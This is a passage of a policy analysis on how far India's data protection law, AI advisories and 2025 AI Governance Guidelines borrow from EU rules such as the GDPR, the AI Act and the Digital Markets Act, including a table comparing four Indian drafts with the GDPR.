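The EU can also offer easier access to its market to countries that adopt laws similar to its own. The clearest example is the adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Japan already had a data protection law, but to get an adequacy decision it had to accept supplementary rules for data from the EU. EU financial regulation contains similar clauses for foreign banks and markets.

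The AI Act does not exempt foreign companies from its requirements when their own country has an equivalent law. If India passed an identical law, a firm in Bengaluru would still have to meet the EU's requirements before it could rank job applicants for a client in Stuttgart. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected little pressure on countries to copy the Act as a way of easing their companies' access to the EU market.

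Even a substantial reward may not persuade a country to meet the EU's terms. ITIF points out that India passed a data protection law with several GDPR features but still has no adequacy decision. A trade agreement could add conditions on AI that the AI Act lacks.

### How to recognise borrowing

Two parliaments facing the same technology may write similar laws independently. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that a resemblance proves little, and suggest checking who acted first and tracing how the EU could have influenced the drafters. Evidence of influence includes matching text or structure, timing that fits, and drafters naming their source.

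A law's resemblance to EU rules and its backers' account of what inspired it can give conflicting evidence of European influence. A country that requires chatbots to identify themselves may not be following the AI Act, since California passed such a law in 2018, before the European Commission had proposed the Act. In Brazil, the politician who steered an early AI bill through the lower house named the EU as the bill's main inspiration, yet the bill left AI to existing sector regulators and looked quite unlike the European draft.

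Dates can also weaken a claim of copying. ITIF states that the EU's proposed Digital Services Act inspired India's rules for online platforms, citing the heavier duties that both put on larger services. India issued its rules in February 2021, about ten weeks after the European Commission published its proposal. But India had published a draft in December 2018 that already included special duties for services with more than five million users. The Indian drafters may have borrowed some details late in the process, but they had proposed regulating by size two years before the Commission published its proposal.

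India's competition policy offers two better candidates for European influence. One is the Competition Commission of India's decision in October 2022 to fine Google for abusing the dominance of Android, its operating system for phones. The European Commission had fined Google over Android four years earlier. Google appealed the Indian order and said it had found more than 50 passages copied from the European decision. The Indian regulator denied copying.

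The timing is consistent with copying, and copied sentences would be much stronger evidence than a similar structure, because two regulators rarely choose the same wording by chance. But both regulators were investigating the same company over the same product, and any two accurate descriptions of how Google licenses Android will look alike. Identical sentences in the regulators' own reasoning would therefore be stronger evidence than identical descriptions. The count of copied sentences also comes from Google, which made it while appealing a large fine. Even if Google was right, the Indian regulator copied a finding about one company and applied it under an existing Indian law, and Parliament had not adopted any European rule.

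The draft Digital Competition Bill is a clearer case of de jure borrowing, at least by its drafters. The EU's Digital Markets Act names certain very large platforms "gatekeepers" and tells them in advance what they may not do, so that a regulator need not prove an abuse each time. The Indian draft takes the same approach under a different label, "systemically significant digital enterprises". The EU adopted its law in 2022, and the Indian draft came out in March 2024. The committee behind the draft had studied the Digital Markets Act, along with British rules inspired by it and Germany's competition law, according to ITIF. The structure, the timing and the committee's own research all point to Europe, though not only to Brussels. (Turkey's drafters stayed closer still and took over the terms "gatekeeper" and "core platform service".)

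India's draft was imitation in Shipan and Volden's terms, because nobody yet knew whether the European rules would make digital markets more competitive. Gatekeepers in Europe had to start complying in the same month that India published the draft. ITIF still described it as a draft in January 2026, nearly two years later. India had a large market, a committee that had studied the EU model and a complete text, but it had not adopted the European approach. Counting draft laws as evidence of the Brussels Effect therefore overstates the effect.

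### Is the AI Act worth copying?

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), Marco Almada, a law professor in Madrid, expects the AI Act to have less influence than the GDPR. He distinguishes friction, which makes the Act difficult to copy, from resistance, which is active opposition to copying it. One source of friction is that many countries lack the technical and legal experts to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Resistance can come from companies that find the rules burdensome, or from governments that want to develop their own approach in the name of digital sovereignty. He points to South Korea's AI law and Japan's AI bill, which focus on innovation and avoid some of the Act's stricter requirements.

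Part of the difficulty in copying the Act is that it was designed around the EU's own powers and institutions. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and its powers over fundamental rights are limited. But it has broad power to regulate the single market, so it wrote much of the Act as product safety law and relied on existing institutions, such as its standards bodies. India's Parliament isn't limited in this way, and it doesn't have comparable institutions to rely on.

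A country can borrow part of the EU AI Act without the rest. Almada describes Brazil's AI bill as taking a framework inspired by the Act and strengthening its protection of fundamental rights. A shortage of experts can also encourage copying, since a ministry with few specialists may find it easier to adapt the Act's 113 articles than to write its own. Copying would help the ministry get a law passed but would not help it enforce that law.

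Almada has also argued, with Anca Radu, that successful export could weaken the rights the Act is meant to protect. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) summarises their argument that product safety law is too limited a template for fundamental rights, and that countries that copy this template will copy its defect. Product safety law works well when engineers can estimate how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. It is much harder to quantify the harm of being refused a job for an unfair reason, or of many small intrusions that are seriously harmful only in combination.

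The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. It gives a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system little beyond an explanation and the chance to complain to an authority. In Europe, she can also use equality law and the GDPR. If India copied only the AI Act, an applicant there would have far fewer remedies, because India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers. She could have no effective claim against the company that rejected her, even if the provider had completed all its documents.

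The best reply is that copying weakens rights only if it replaces something better. Where applicants have no protection now, a duty to test the software for bias is an improvement, even if it was designed for products. Other parliaments can also add the individual rights that the EU left to its other laws. The danger is greatest where a government passes a law like the AI Act and then considers the matter settled. It would be sensible to judge any Indian bill partly by what it would let a rejected applicant do.

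Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, questions whether "export" is the right word. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments face a common problem, nobody knows the best solution, and no single government sets the rules. They watch each other's attempts and copy what seems to work in conditions like their own. Crum thinks this describes AI regulation better than the Brussels Effect does, partly because the Act leaves so much open. It requires providers to manage risks but leaves the details to later standards and codes, which European bodies develop in contact with experts and companies elsewhere. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, while general-purpose models are supervised centrally, and one of these arrangements may eventually matter much more than the other. He expects other countries to copy specific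 provisions, especially the bans, rather than the whole Act.

There is some evidence of mutual learning. Europe took ISO/IEC 42001 from ISO, and Almada notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD. An open-ended law may still be easier to copy than a precise one, because each country can fill in the details to suit itself. Mutual learning would also require the EU to learn from India. Indian drafters studied the Digital Markets Act closely, but in the ISO and OECD examples Europe borrowed from international bodies, and India is not a member of the OECD. Crum regards the two theories as points on a spectrum, and for India the exchange still seems rather one-sided.

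ITIF is more critical, calling the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and arguing that the EU uses its market to push laws onto poorer countries that had no say in them. In its view, these laws use up scarce public money, hold back local firms and favour Western companies that can already afford to comply. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those that gave it more than $10,000 in the past financial year. ITIF's arguments may still be right, but several of these companies have a financial interest in its conclusion because they would have to comply with the laws it opposes.

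ITIF's own findings count against the word "imperialism". It reports that India and South Africa have chosen to avoid rules like the AI Act's, and that of the four countries in its August 2025 survey, only Brazil had adopted or proposed such a law. ITIF also identifies no EU demand behind India's draft digital competition bill. A government that can and does refuse European rules is not under imperial rule, though a small country that depends on European trade may have less choice.

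Some of the economic evidence is weak too. ITIF cites a study that linked tighter restrictions on data to a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output and a 7.8% fall in Indonesia's between 2013 and 2018. But most of South Africa's data protection law came into force only in 2020, and Indonesia passed its own in 2022, so these figures don't measure the economic effect of GDPR-style laws in either country. ITIF's preferred alternatives include the voluntary privacy arrangements of APEC, a Pacific trade forum. Of the four countries, only Indonesia is a member.

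ITIF's stronger objection is that countries outside the EU have no vote on EU law. This matters even to a country that copies the AI Act willingly, because the EU can later change the Act. A government that had copied the high-risk rules with their original deadline would have had only days, in July 2026, to decide whether to amend its law or enforce duties that the EU had just postponed.

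## What India took from the GDPR and what it left out

India spent six years writing a data protection law, using the GDPR as its main foreign model, and published several versions. Comparing the versions shows which European provisions India adopted and when it dropped any of them.

### From a privacy judgment to an Act

The law began with a court challenge to Aadhaar, the Indian government's biometric identity scheme. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, brought the case, and the government argued that the constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that it did. The judges based the right on Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty, and held that it covers "informational privacy", according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that analyses bills. The state can still interfere with privacy, but only in proportion to the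 need.

That summer the government had also appointed a committee on data protection under B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge. It submitted its report and a draft bill on 27 July 2018, two months after the GDPR began to apply. PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy* describes the report's central idea, that a company holding someone's data has a fiduciary relationship with that person, much as a doctor has with a patient. Indian drafters have therefore written "data fiduciary" where the GDPR has "controller", and "data principal" where it has "data subject".

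The government introduced a revised bill in December 2019, with wider exemptions for the state and looser rules on sending data abroad. A joint committee of both houses studied it for two years and then asked for a stricter law. According to Surya (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a briefing for PRS, the committee wanted the law to cover non-personal data as well, require companies to report every data breach within 72 hours, and no longer let them cite trade secrets to stop people from taking their data elsewhere.

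The Indian government withdrew its 2019 data protection bill in August 2022. It published a new draft that November and introduced the final version on 3 August 2023. The Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act became law eight days later. It has 44 sections, while the 2019 bill had 98.

The Act then had no start date for more than two years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the final version of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) on 13 November 2025, ten months after a draft. The official edition of the Parliament of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) gives the timetable. The sections that create the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect the day the final rules came out. Registration of consent managers, which are companies that handle people's consents for them, followed a year later. Nearly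 all companies' duties and individuals' rights start eighteen months after the rules came out, in May 2027, so an Indian user has no enforceable rights under the Act today.

The Act's controversial amendment to the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records, did take effect at once. The clause that already let officials withhold some personal information had a public interest exception, which the amendment removed. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information* that Supreme Court judges hearing petitions against the change spoke of the need to balance privacy with the right to information.

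An association of 21 news publishers, including companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, has brought a separate challenge. On 27 October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to its petition. The publishers object that the Act has no exemption for journalism, so a reporter investigating an official might have to notify him, get his consent and erase his data on request. They also object to section 36, which lets the government demand information from any company that holds personal data, without a judge's approval. Roy and Chatterjee report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* that the judges refused to suspend the law before hearing the government and set the next hearing for 17 November.

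The drafting history supports the publishers. The 2018 draft and the 2019 bill both exempted journalism, and the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism. India's final law has no such exemption, so it is stricter than Europe's on this point, and the stricter rule protects officials from reporters.

### The four texts compared

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has long compared national data laws by counting how many features of the European model each one contains. The table below applies a simple version of his method to twelve features. "Kept" means an Indian text has broadly the same provision as the GDPR. "Partly" means it has a narrower version or lacks an important condition. The two middle columns are based on the Parliament of India's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019), in an edition that marks changes from the 2018 draft, and on Surya's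 comparison.

| Feature | GDPR | 2018 draft | 2019 bill | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for processing | Consent or one of five others, including a company's "legitimate interests" | Kept: consent, state functions, legal duties, emergencies, employment, purposes the regulator approves | Kept: much the same list | Partly: consent or listed uses, with no general ground for business needs |
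| Sensitive data | Stricter rules for health, religion, biometrics and so on | Kept: also covers caste, finances and passwords | Kept: without passwords | Absent |
| Access and erasure | Both | Partly: access, but no right to erasure | Kept | Partly: both, but only where the person consented or volunteered the data |
| Portability | Right to take data elsewhere | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| Automated decisions | Right not to face significant decisions made solely by machine | Absent | Absent | Absent |
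| Impact assessments | Before high-risk processing | Kept: mainly for companies the regulator names | Kept | Partly: periodic, for companies the government names |
| Breach notice | To the regulator, and to people at high risk | Kept: to the regulator, which decides whether the company must tell people | Kept | Kept: to the regulator and everyone affected |
| Transfers abroad | Only with adequate protection or safeguards | Kept: similar conditions, plus a copy of all data in India | Partly: conditions only for sensitive and "critical" data | Absent: free, except to countries the government restricts |
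| Independent regulator | Full independence, terms of at least four years | Kept: a judge leads the selection, five-year terms | Partly: three senior officials select the members | Partly: the government appoints members for two years, renewable |
| Limits on state exemptions | A law must authorise them, and they must be necessary and proportionate | Kept | Partly: by government order, with safeguards the government sets | Absent: by government notification, with no safeguards required |
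| Fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Kept: up to 150 million rupees or 4% | Kept | Partly: up to 2.5 billion rupees, whatever the turnover |
| Reach beyond the border | Foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor them | Kept: business, sales or profiling in India | Kept | Partly: sales only |

The 2018 draft keeps ten of the twelve features in full and one in part. The 2019 bill keeps eight in full and three in part. The 2023 Act keeps only one in full and six in part. If a partly kept feature counts as half, the totals are 10½, 9½ and 4.

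Most of the resemblance to the GDPR disappeared between 2019 and 2023. Anyone assessing the Brussels Effect in July 2018 would have found an almost complete copy of the GDPR in India's draft bill, and would have badly misjudged the law India eventually passed.

### What the count cannot show

The count gives every feature the same weight. The total fell by only one point between 2018 and 2019 because a new right to erasure offset some of the losses. But the same revision gave the government the power to exempt its own agencies by order, which matters far more than the right to erasure.

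The 2019 bill and the 2023 Act both get half a point for an independent regulator, even though their terms of appointment differ. Under the 2019 bill, members would have served five years and could not have been reappointed, so they would have had little reason to please the government. Under the 2023 Act, they serve two years and depend on the government for another term. Surya notes that India's competition regulator has five-year terms and that the Supreme Court has criticised short renewable terms on tribunals for increasing the government's influence. The Board also has fewer powers than a European regulator. It can investigate and fine but cannot issue guidance or regulations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*.

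A different list of features would give different totals. Adding compensation for harm would lower the Act's relative score further, because the 2018 draft and the 2019 bill both provided for it and the Act does not. Under the Act, fines go to the government. When its main duties start in May 2027, the Act will repeal section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which lets people claim compensation from companies that fail to protect sensitive data. The list also leaves out Indian inventions such as consent managers, the right to name someone to exercise one's rights after death, and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees for individuals who breach their own duties, such as not filing frivolous complaints.

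Breach notice is the only feature that the Act keeps in full, and even that may not have come from Europe. California required companies to notify people of breaches about fifteen years before the GDPR applied.

Privacy Security Academy's *Comparison* (2020) used a different measure, suited to lawyers who advise companies. It graded the 2019 bill by how much a company that already followed the GDPR would have to change, from little or nothing to a major overhaul. A law that dropped half the GDPR could still do well on this measure, because obeying weaker rules takes such a company no extra work, but it would be much less satisfactory to an Indian user who had hoped for European rights.

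Finally, the count covers only the statutes, but the Act leaves 25 listed matters, plus a catch-all, for the government to settle by rules. The 2025 Rules have already tightened the law on transfers by letting the government require companies it designates as significant to keep specified data in India. Most of the Act has not yet taken effect, and it has not been enforced so far.

### European words, fewer European duties

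The Act's wording is clearer evidence of European influence. Its definition of processing is a long list of operations that ends almost exactly as the GDPR's does, including the phrase "disclosure by transmission, dissemination or otherwise making available". The Act defines a data fiduciary as whoever determines the "purpose and means" of processing, which is also how the GDPR defines a controller.

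The definition of consent moved closer to Europe's. The 2018 and 2019 drafts required consent to be free, informed, specific, clear and capable of being withdrawn. The 2023 Act requires it to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through "a clear affirmative action". Apart from "unconditional", these are the GDPR's own terms. India was therefore still using European wording in 2023, even as it removed European duties.

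The 2023 Act also weakened the committee's fiduciary idea. Under the 2018 draft, anyone who processed a person's personal data owed that person a duty to do so fairly and reasonably, and the 2019 bill kept a similar requirement. The 2023 Act has no such duty and allows processing for any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid, as long as the person consents or one of the listed uses applies. It still calls companies fiduciaries, but without the duty the word means much less than it usually does.

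### Why the likeness faded

India's move away from the GDPR has at least four possible explanations, each of which fits some provisions better than others. When the government withdrew the 2019 bill, it cited the 81 amendments proposed by the parliamentary committee and promised a wider set of laws. Those reasons explain why the government started again, but not why the new law was so much weaker than the committee had wanted.

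Industry lobbying is a common explanation for the withdrawal. *The former Indian DPB, California's CCPA and the European GDPR* attributes it to "severe pushback" from industry. Companies appear to have disliked the limits on sending data abroad, which NASSCOM, the association of Indian technology companies, highlighted in its summary *Protection of Personal Data Bill, 2018* (2018). The 2018 draft required a copy of all personal data to stay in India, the 2019 bill applied this only to sensitive data, and the Act dropped the requirement. This sequence fits lobbying well, though it does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

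The United States also objected to these provisions, and in those years its trade representative listed India's plans to keep data within the country among foreign trade barriers. Because American officials, American companies and Indian exporters all wanted the rule dropped, we can't tell from its removal whose objection mattered most.

The change in fines also suggests that large companies benefited. Under the 2019 bill, a company that failed to secure its data could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Act caps the fine at 2.5 billion rupees, which was about $30 million when Parliament passed it. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fell from $4 billion to about $30 million. For companies with a turnover below 62.5 billion rupees (2.5 billion divided by 0.04), the Act's maximum is higher than the bill's, although the Board must consider how a fine would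 affect the company.

Concern for small firms is therefore a weak explanation of the fines, but it does explain other changes. Carnegie India (2019) criticised the Srikrishna committee for failing to weigh the economic costs of a GDPR-style law against its benefits. The 2018 draft's exemption for small businesses covered only those that processed data by hand, earned no more than two million rupees a year and handled the data of no more than 100 people in any one day, so few technology companies could have used it. The Act explicitly lets the government exempt startups, whether or not they use computers, from the duties to give notice, keep data accurate, delete it after use and answer requests for access.

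The best-documented explanation is that the state wanted exemptions for itself, because each version made them wider:

- In 2018, processing for national security needed a law passed by Parliament, had to follow the procedure in that law, and had to be necessary and proportionate.
- In 2019, the government could exempt any agency by order if it thought this "necessary or expedient", but it had to record its reasons and set safeguards.
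- In 2023, it only has to issue a notification, for purposes that include security and public order.

Corporate lobbying is unlikely to explain these changes, because companies had little to gain from them. The successive texts show who gained at each step, but not anyone's motives. Surya warns that an exempt agency could combine data from across the government into full profiles of citizens, and doubts that this would meet the Supreme Court's test of proportionality.

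Comparing the Indian exemptions with the GDPR alone would be unfair, because the GDPR does not cover national security either. In Europe, other laws and courts limit what intelligence agencies can do. In Surya's British example, a minister must approve a warrant before an agency can process personal data in bulk, and a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's decision. The Srikrishna committee had expected India to pass a separate law of this kind, but India never did, so even copying the whole GDPR would not have given it Europe's limits on intelligence agencies.

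None of the four explanations accounts for India leaving out the GDPR's right on automated decisions. The committee omitted it from the first draft, before lobbying over the bill had properly begun.

### What the omissions mean for AI

The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else was legally required to publish. The Act's example is a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views. An AI developer could copy her posts to train a model without telling her or asking her permission, and would not have to delete them if she asked. The GDPR has no such general exemption, so a developer who collects public posts in Europe still needs a legal basis.

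The more cautious 2018 draft and 2019 bill would have let the regulator allow the use of public data without consent, subject to safeguards. The 2023 Act excludes such data entirely, so the Board has no authority over it.

But developers cannot rely on the exemption for everything on the public internet. It covers what the blogger posted, but not a photograph of her that a friend posted or a newspaper article about her. It is hard for a developer copying millions of pages to separate these. A European developer could try to justify using the friend's photograph by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the blogger's, but the Indian Act has no such ground. Under the Act, a developer would need her consent or another exemption. It might argue that training a model is "research" or "statistical" work, which the Act exempts if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular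 person. It is unclear whether that would cover a commercial chatbot, and no enforcement case can test the question until the duties start.

Face recognition shows how much the public-data exemption could matter. The EU's AI Act bans building face databases by scraping the internet, and several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built one. India's Act would not apply to a company that copied selfies Indians had posted on their own public profiles. A person might still argue that the exemption doesn't cover the numerical template that software makes from her face, since she never published it, but that argument is untested. Earlier drafts of the Indian law would have treated biometric data as sensitive, but the Act has no category for sensitive data. It also doesn't cover foreign companies that profile Indians without offering them goods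 or services.

India left out the GDPR's right on automated decisions, which matters most to people like the applicant in Pune whom hiring software rejects. Under the GDPR, she could object to a decision made solely by software if it had legal or similarly serious effects. Even if a contract or her explicit consent allowed such a decision, she could ask for a human to review it and could contest the result. A company can sometimes avoid these rules by having a person approve the software's decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

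The nearest Indian equivalent requires companies to keep data complete, accurate and consistent when they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This would help the Pune applicant if the software had recorded the wrong degree, but not if every fact about her was correct and the model had learned to mark down people with her surname.

She may not even be able to find out what data the employer used. The Act gives her rights to access, correct and erase her data only where she consented to its use or volunteered it. Employers may also process data without consent "for the purposes of employment". If that covers recruitment, as the earlier drafts expressly did, an employer relying on it could refuse her request for access. If it does not, the employer would have to rely on her consent or on her having sent in the application, and she would keep her rights. A startup that the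 government had exempted would not have to give her access in either case.

The earlier drafts would also have helped her by defining harm to include discriminatory treatment, loss of employment, and the denial of a service or benefit because of an "evaluative decision". Companies doing risky processing would have had to assess such harms in advance, and the regulator could have stopped the processing. People who suffered harm could have sought compensation. These provisions didn't mention AI but would have applied to many automated decisions, including some that a human formally approved. For AI, their removal is probably a greater loss than the absence of a separate right against automated decisions, because the GDPR's version of that right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

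The Rules contain one provision on algorithms. Companies that the government designates as significant must take care to verify that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights under the Act. Those rights do not include a fair hearing or freedom from discrimination, so it is unclear what a company would have to check for beyond consent, security and access.

During the Act's first five years, the government can also exempt any company or class of companies, including AI companies, from any provision for as long as it specifies. The 2019 bill was more limited. It would have let AI developers test products in a "sandbox" for up to three years under relaxed rules, with the regulator setting safeguards and compensation for participants.

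### What the case supports

India's experience is evidence of limited de jure diffusion. Its data protection law adopted European definitions and the GDPR's basic structure of notice, consent, individual rights, duties on companies and a regulator with the power to fine. Like the GDPR, it also applies to foreign companies. Without the GDPR, Indian drafters would probably have written a rather different law.

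The European model had much less influence on the government's own power, even though the process began with a Supreme Court judgment that protected citizens against the state. The court could declare a right to privacy, but the government controlled the drafting of the law meant to protect it. A foreign model could not change that, especially since the EU had little to offer in return, and India still has no adequacy decision.

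The timing suggests that India began by imitating Europe. The committee finished its draft two months after the GDPR took effect, so it could not have known how well the European rules worked. By 2023 Indian officials had five years of European experience to draw on, and they dropped much of what the committee had copied. They may have learned from Europe's difficulties with cost and slow enforcement, but that does not explain the wider state exemptions, since nothing in the GDPR's record suggested that its limits on government agencies were too strict.

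India passed the Act six years after the judgment, and the main duties will not apply until almost ten years after the judgment. This delay is another reason not to count draft laws as examples of European regulation spreading.

### Where data protection is a poor guide to AI law

European leaders encouraged the comparison between data protection and AI regulation. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, both called for a GDPR for AI, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. But India had reasons to pass a data protection law that do not apply to AI.

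The Puttaswamy judgment was the most important source of pressure for a data protection law in India. After the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, a government without such a law could be accused of failing to protect that right. No Indian judgment has created a comparable duty to regulate AI. Courts could extend the right to privacy or the right to equality to automated decisions, but they would probably do so case by case, starting with government systems.

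Data protection was also a much more settled field than AI law, which has no comparable history. The OECD published its privacy guidelines in 1980 and the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995, so the Srikrishna committee could draw on decades of experience even though the GDPR itself was new.

The GDPR is also structured differently from the AI Act. It applies one set of principles to nearly everyone who processes personal data. A country can adopt those principles, create a regulator and let it work out the details through complaints. The AI Act's high-risk rules need technical standards before they can be applied in this way. But it is easier to copy only parts of the AI Act, since a chatbot notice or a single ban works on its own, whereas a right to access personal data is of little use if nobody has to tell people which organisations hold their data.

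Many risks from AI do not involve personal data. An AI system that controls a power grid could fail, or someone could use a chatbot to plan an attack, without any breach of privacy. The people who want those risks regulated are often security officials and engineers, who had a smaller part in the data protection debate. India's reluctance to limit state surveillance is therefore weak evidence of whether it would require safety tests for AI in power stations. It is much better evidence of what India would do about face recognition by the police, because the government would again be writing rules for its own agencies.

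Much of the early opposition to India's data protection bill concerned a provision on keeping data in India, which India had added to the European model. The dispute drew in foreign governments and exporters. The AI Act has no close parallel to this provision, and an Indian AI bill without one might meet less resistance from abroad, or at least a different kind.

The biggest difference between the GDPR and the AI Act as models for India may be how quickly they change. The GDPR's text hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, so India could draft its data protection law slowly without its model going out of date. The EU amended the AI Act before the high-risk rules had started. If India took another six years to write an AI law, the European text it began with might no longer be in force.

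## India's AI advisories and voluntary guidelines

India responded to AI much faster than it wrote a data protection law, because it did so without legislating. Since late 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has sent companies advisories on AI stating what it expects them to do. In November 2025 it added voluntary guidelines for everyone who develops or uses AI in India.

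### How an advisory works

An advisory has no statutory force. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) explains that it can only clarify existing legal duties. Companies still take advisories seriously because their immunity for what users post depends on due diligence. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act grants this immunity, known as safe harbour, to "intermediaries" such as social networks, search engines and web hosts. Rule 3 of the government's 2021 internet rules (the IT Rules) sets out what due diligence involves. For example, a platform must tell its users not to impersonate people or spread misinformation, and must make reasonable efforts to stop them.

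If someone posts a fake video of a shopkeeper insulting his customers and the shopkeeper sues the platform, the platform will claim safe harbour, its legal immunity for what users post. If it has ignored an advisory on deepfakes, the shopkeeper's lawyer can argue that it failed in its due diligence and lost that immunity. A court would have to decide, because the ministry can't cancel safe harbour by letter, but few platforms would want to take that risk. Tripathy (2024), a law firm's commentary in *Analysis*, concludes that an advisory may not bind a company, but that ignoring it could still put the company in breach of rules that do. The government encouraged this view in February 2024, when it told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that platforms would breach the IT Rules if they neglected the due diligence described in its latest advisory.

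The threat is strong only where an advisory repeats a duty already in the rules. A company that ignores a new demand has broken no law, but its lawyers may still tell it to comply because they can't be sure which demands a court would consider new.

Safe harbour also matters less to AI developers, who may not have it. Section 79 protects a company that passes on other people's content without modifying it, but a chatbot writes its own answers. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* suggests that the immunity would not cover many systems that generate content. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that protection depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The threat of losing safe harbour therefore applies mainly to social media companies, and much less to companies that build the models.

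### The permission step of March 2024

MeitY's first advisories on AI were about deepfakes. In November 2023 it asked the largest social networks to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint, and on 26 December it reminded all intermediaries of their duties under Rule 3.

Early in 2024, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer violated the IT Rules and criminal law. A national election was weeks away, and the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes what followed as part of the government's growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote.

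On 1 March, India's IT ministry (MeitY) issued *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The ministry told "all intermediaries / platforms" to get "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users an AI model that was "under-testing / unreliable". It also gave them 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

This went further than the AI Act, under which most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products and nobody needs a government's permission to release a chatbot. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could describe all of them. Tripathy points out that India had no testing standard or recognised laboratories to show that a model was reliable enough, and that the ministry had not explained how to apply for permission.

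Startups protested that only giant companies could afford the testing and approvals. Sinha objected that the advisory cited no law giving the government power to require prior approval. On 4 March two ministers tried to narrow the advisory. Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that only "significant" platforms needed permission and that startups did not. He called permission an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. Sinha asked what law allowed the government to offer such insurance, and why startups should be denied it if it was worth having. The Wire (2024) reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said the advisory covered social media platforms but not those working in healthcare or agriculture. Taken literally, Vaishnaw's version left out Gemini, which is not a social media platform.

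The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The table compares the two texts, with the second as summarized in Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. The last column relies mainly on Tripathy and on AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

| What the ministry asked for | 1 March | 15 March | Already in the IT Rules? |
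|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested models | Yes | Dropped | No |
| A status report within 15 days | Yes | Dropped | No |
| AI that does not help users share unlawful content | Yes | Kept, and widened to cover all Indian laws | Yes |
| Telling users the consequences of sharing such content | Yes | Kept | Yes |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Yes | Kept | Only as far as misinformation |
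| A warning that the output may be unreliable | Yes | Kept | No |
| A permanent identifier on content that could serve as a deepfake | Yes | Kept | No |

The clause on bias most resembles the AI Act, but it had little legal support, since Rule 3 does not list bias among the kinds of content platforms must keep out. It was also stricter than the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, while MeitY told platforms not to permit any bias at all. Tripathy doubts that anyone could fully comply. In many Indian languages, for example, nouns have a gender, so a system may produce gendered text where the user expected neutral wording.

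The new text included neither minister's exemption. AZB & Partners note that it still addressed all intermediaries and "platforms", a word that neither the Act nor the IT Rules define. The advisory therefore covered startups, although Chandrasekhar's posts had exempted them. According to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024), the ministry sent the advisory to eight large social media companies "for now".

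Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. MeitY did correct its mistake within two weeks, which would have been impossible with a statute. But advisories don't require public consultation, which might have exposed the problem before the ministry issued this one.

In March 2026 the ministry proposed giving its advisories legal force. Draft Rule 3(4), described in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), would make complying with the ministry's advisories, directions and codes part of due diligence. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that each of these would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act. The permission requirement of 1 March would have failed this test because it stated no legal basis. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand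 Online Censorship* (2026) objects that, to keep their safe harbour, platforms would have to follow executive notices issued without a court order.

The proposal was not yet in force in August 2026, when an official said the ministry might introduce it separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). MeitY still issues advisories. One reported this month in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users.

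### What the 2025 Guidelines recommend

MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after the ministry received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. The committee found that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks", because regulators could deal with many of those risks under existing laws.

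The Guidelines begin with seven principles, or "sutras", which the committee adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
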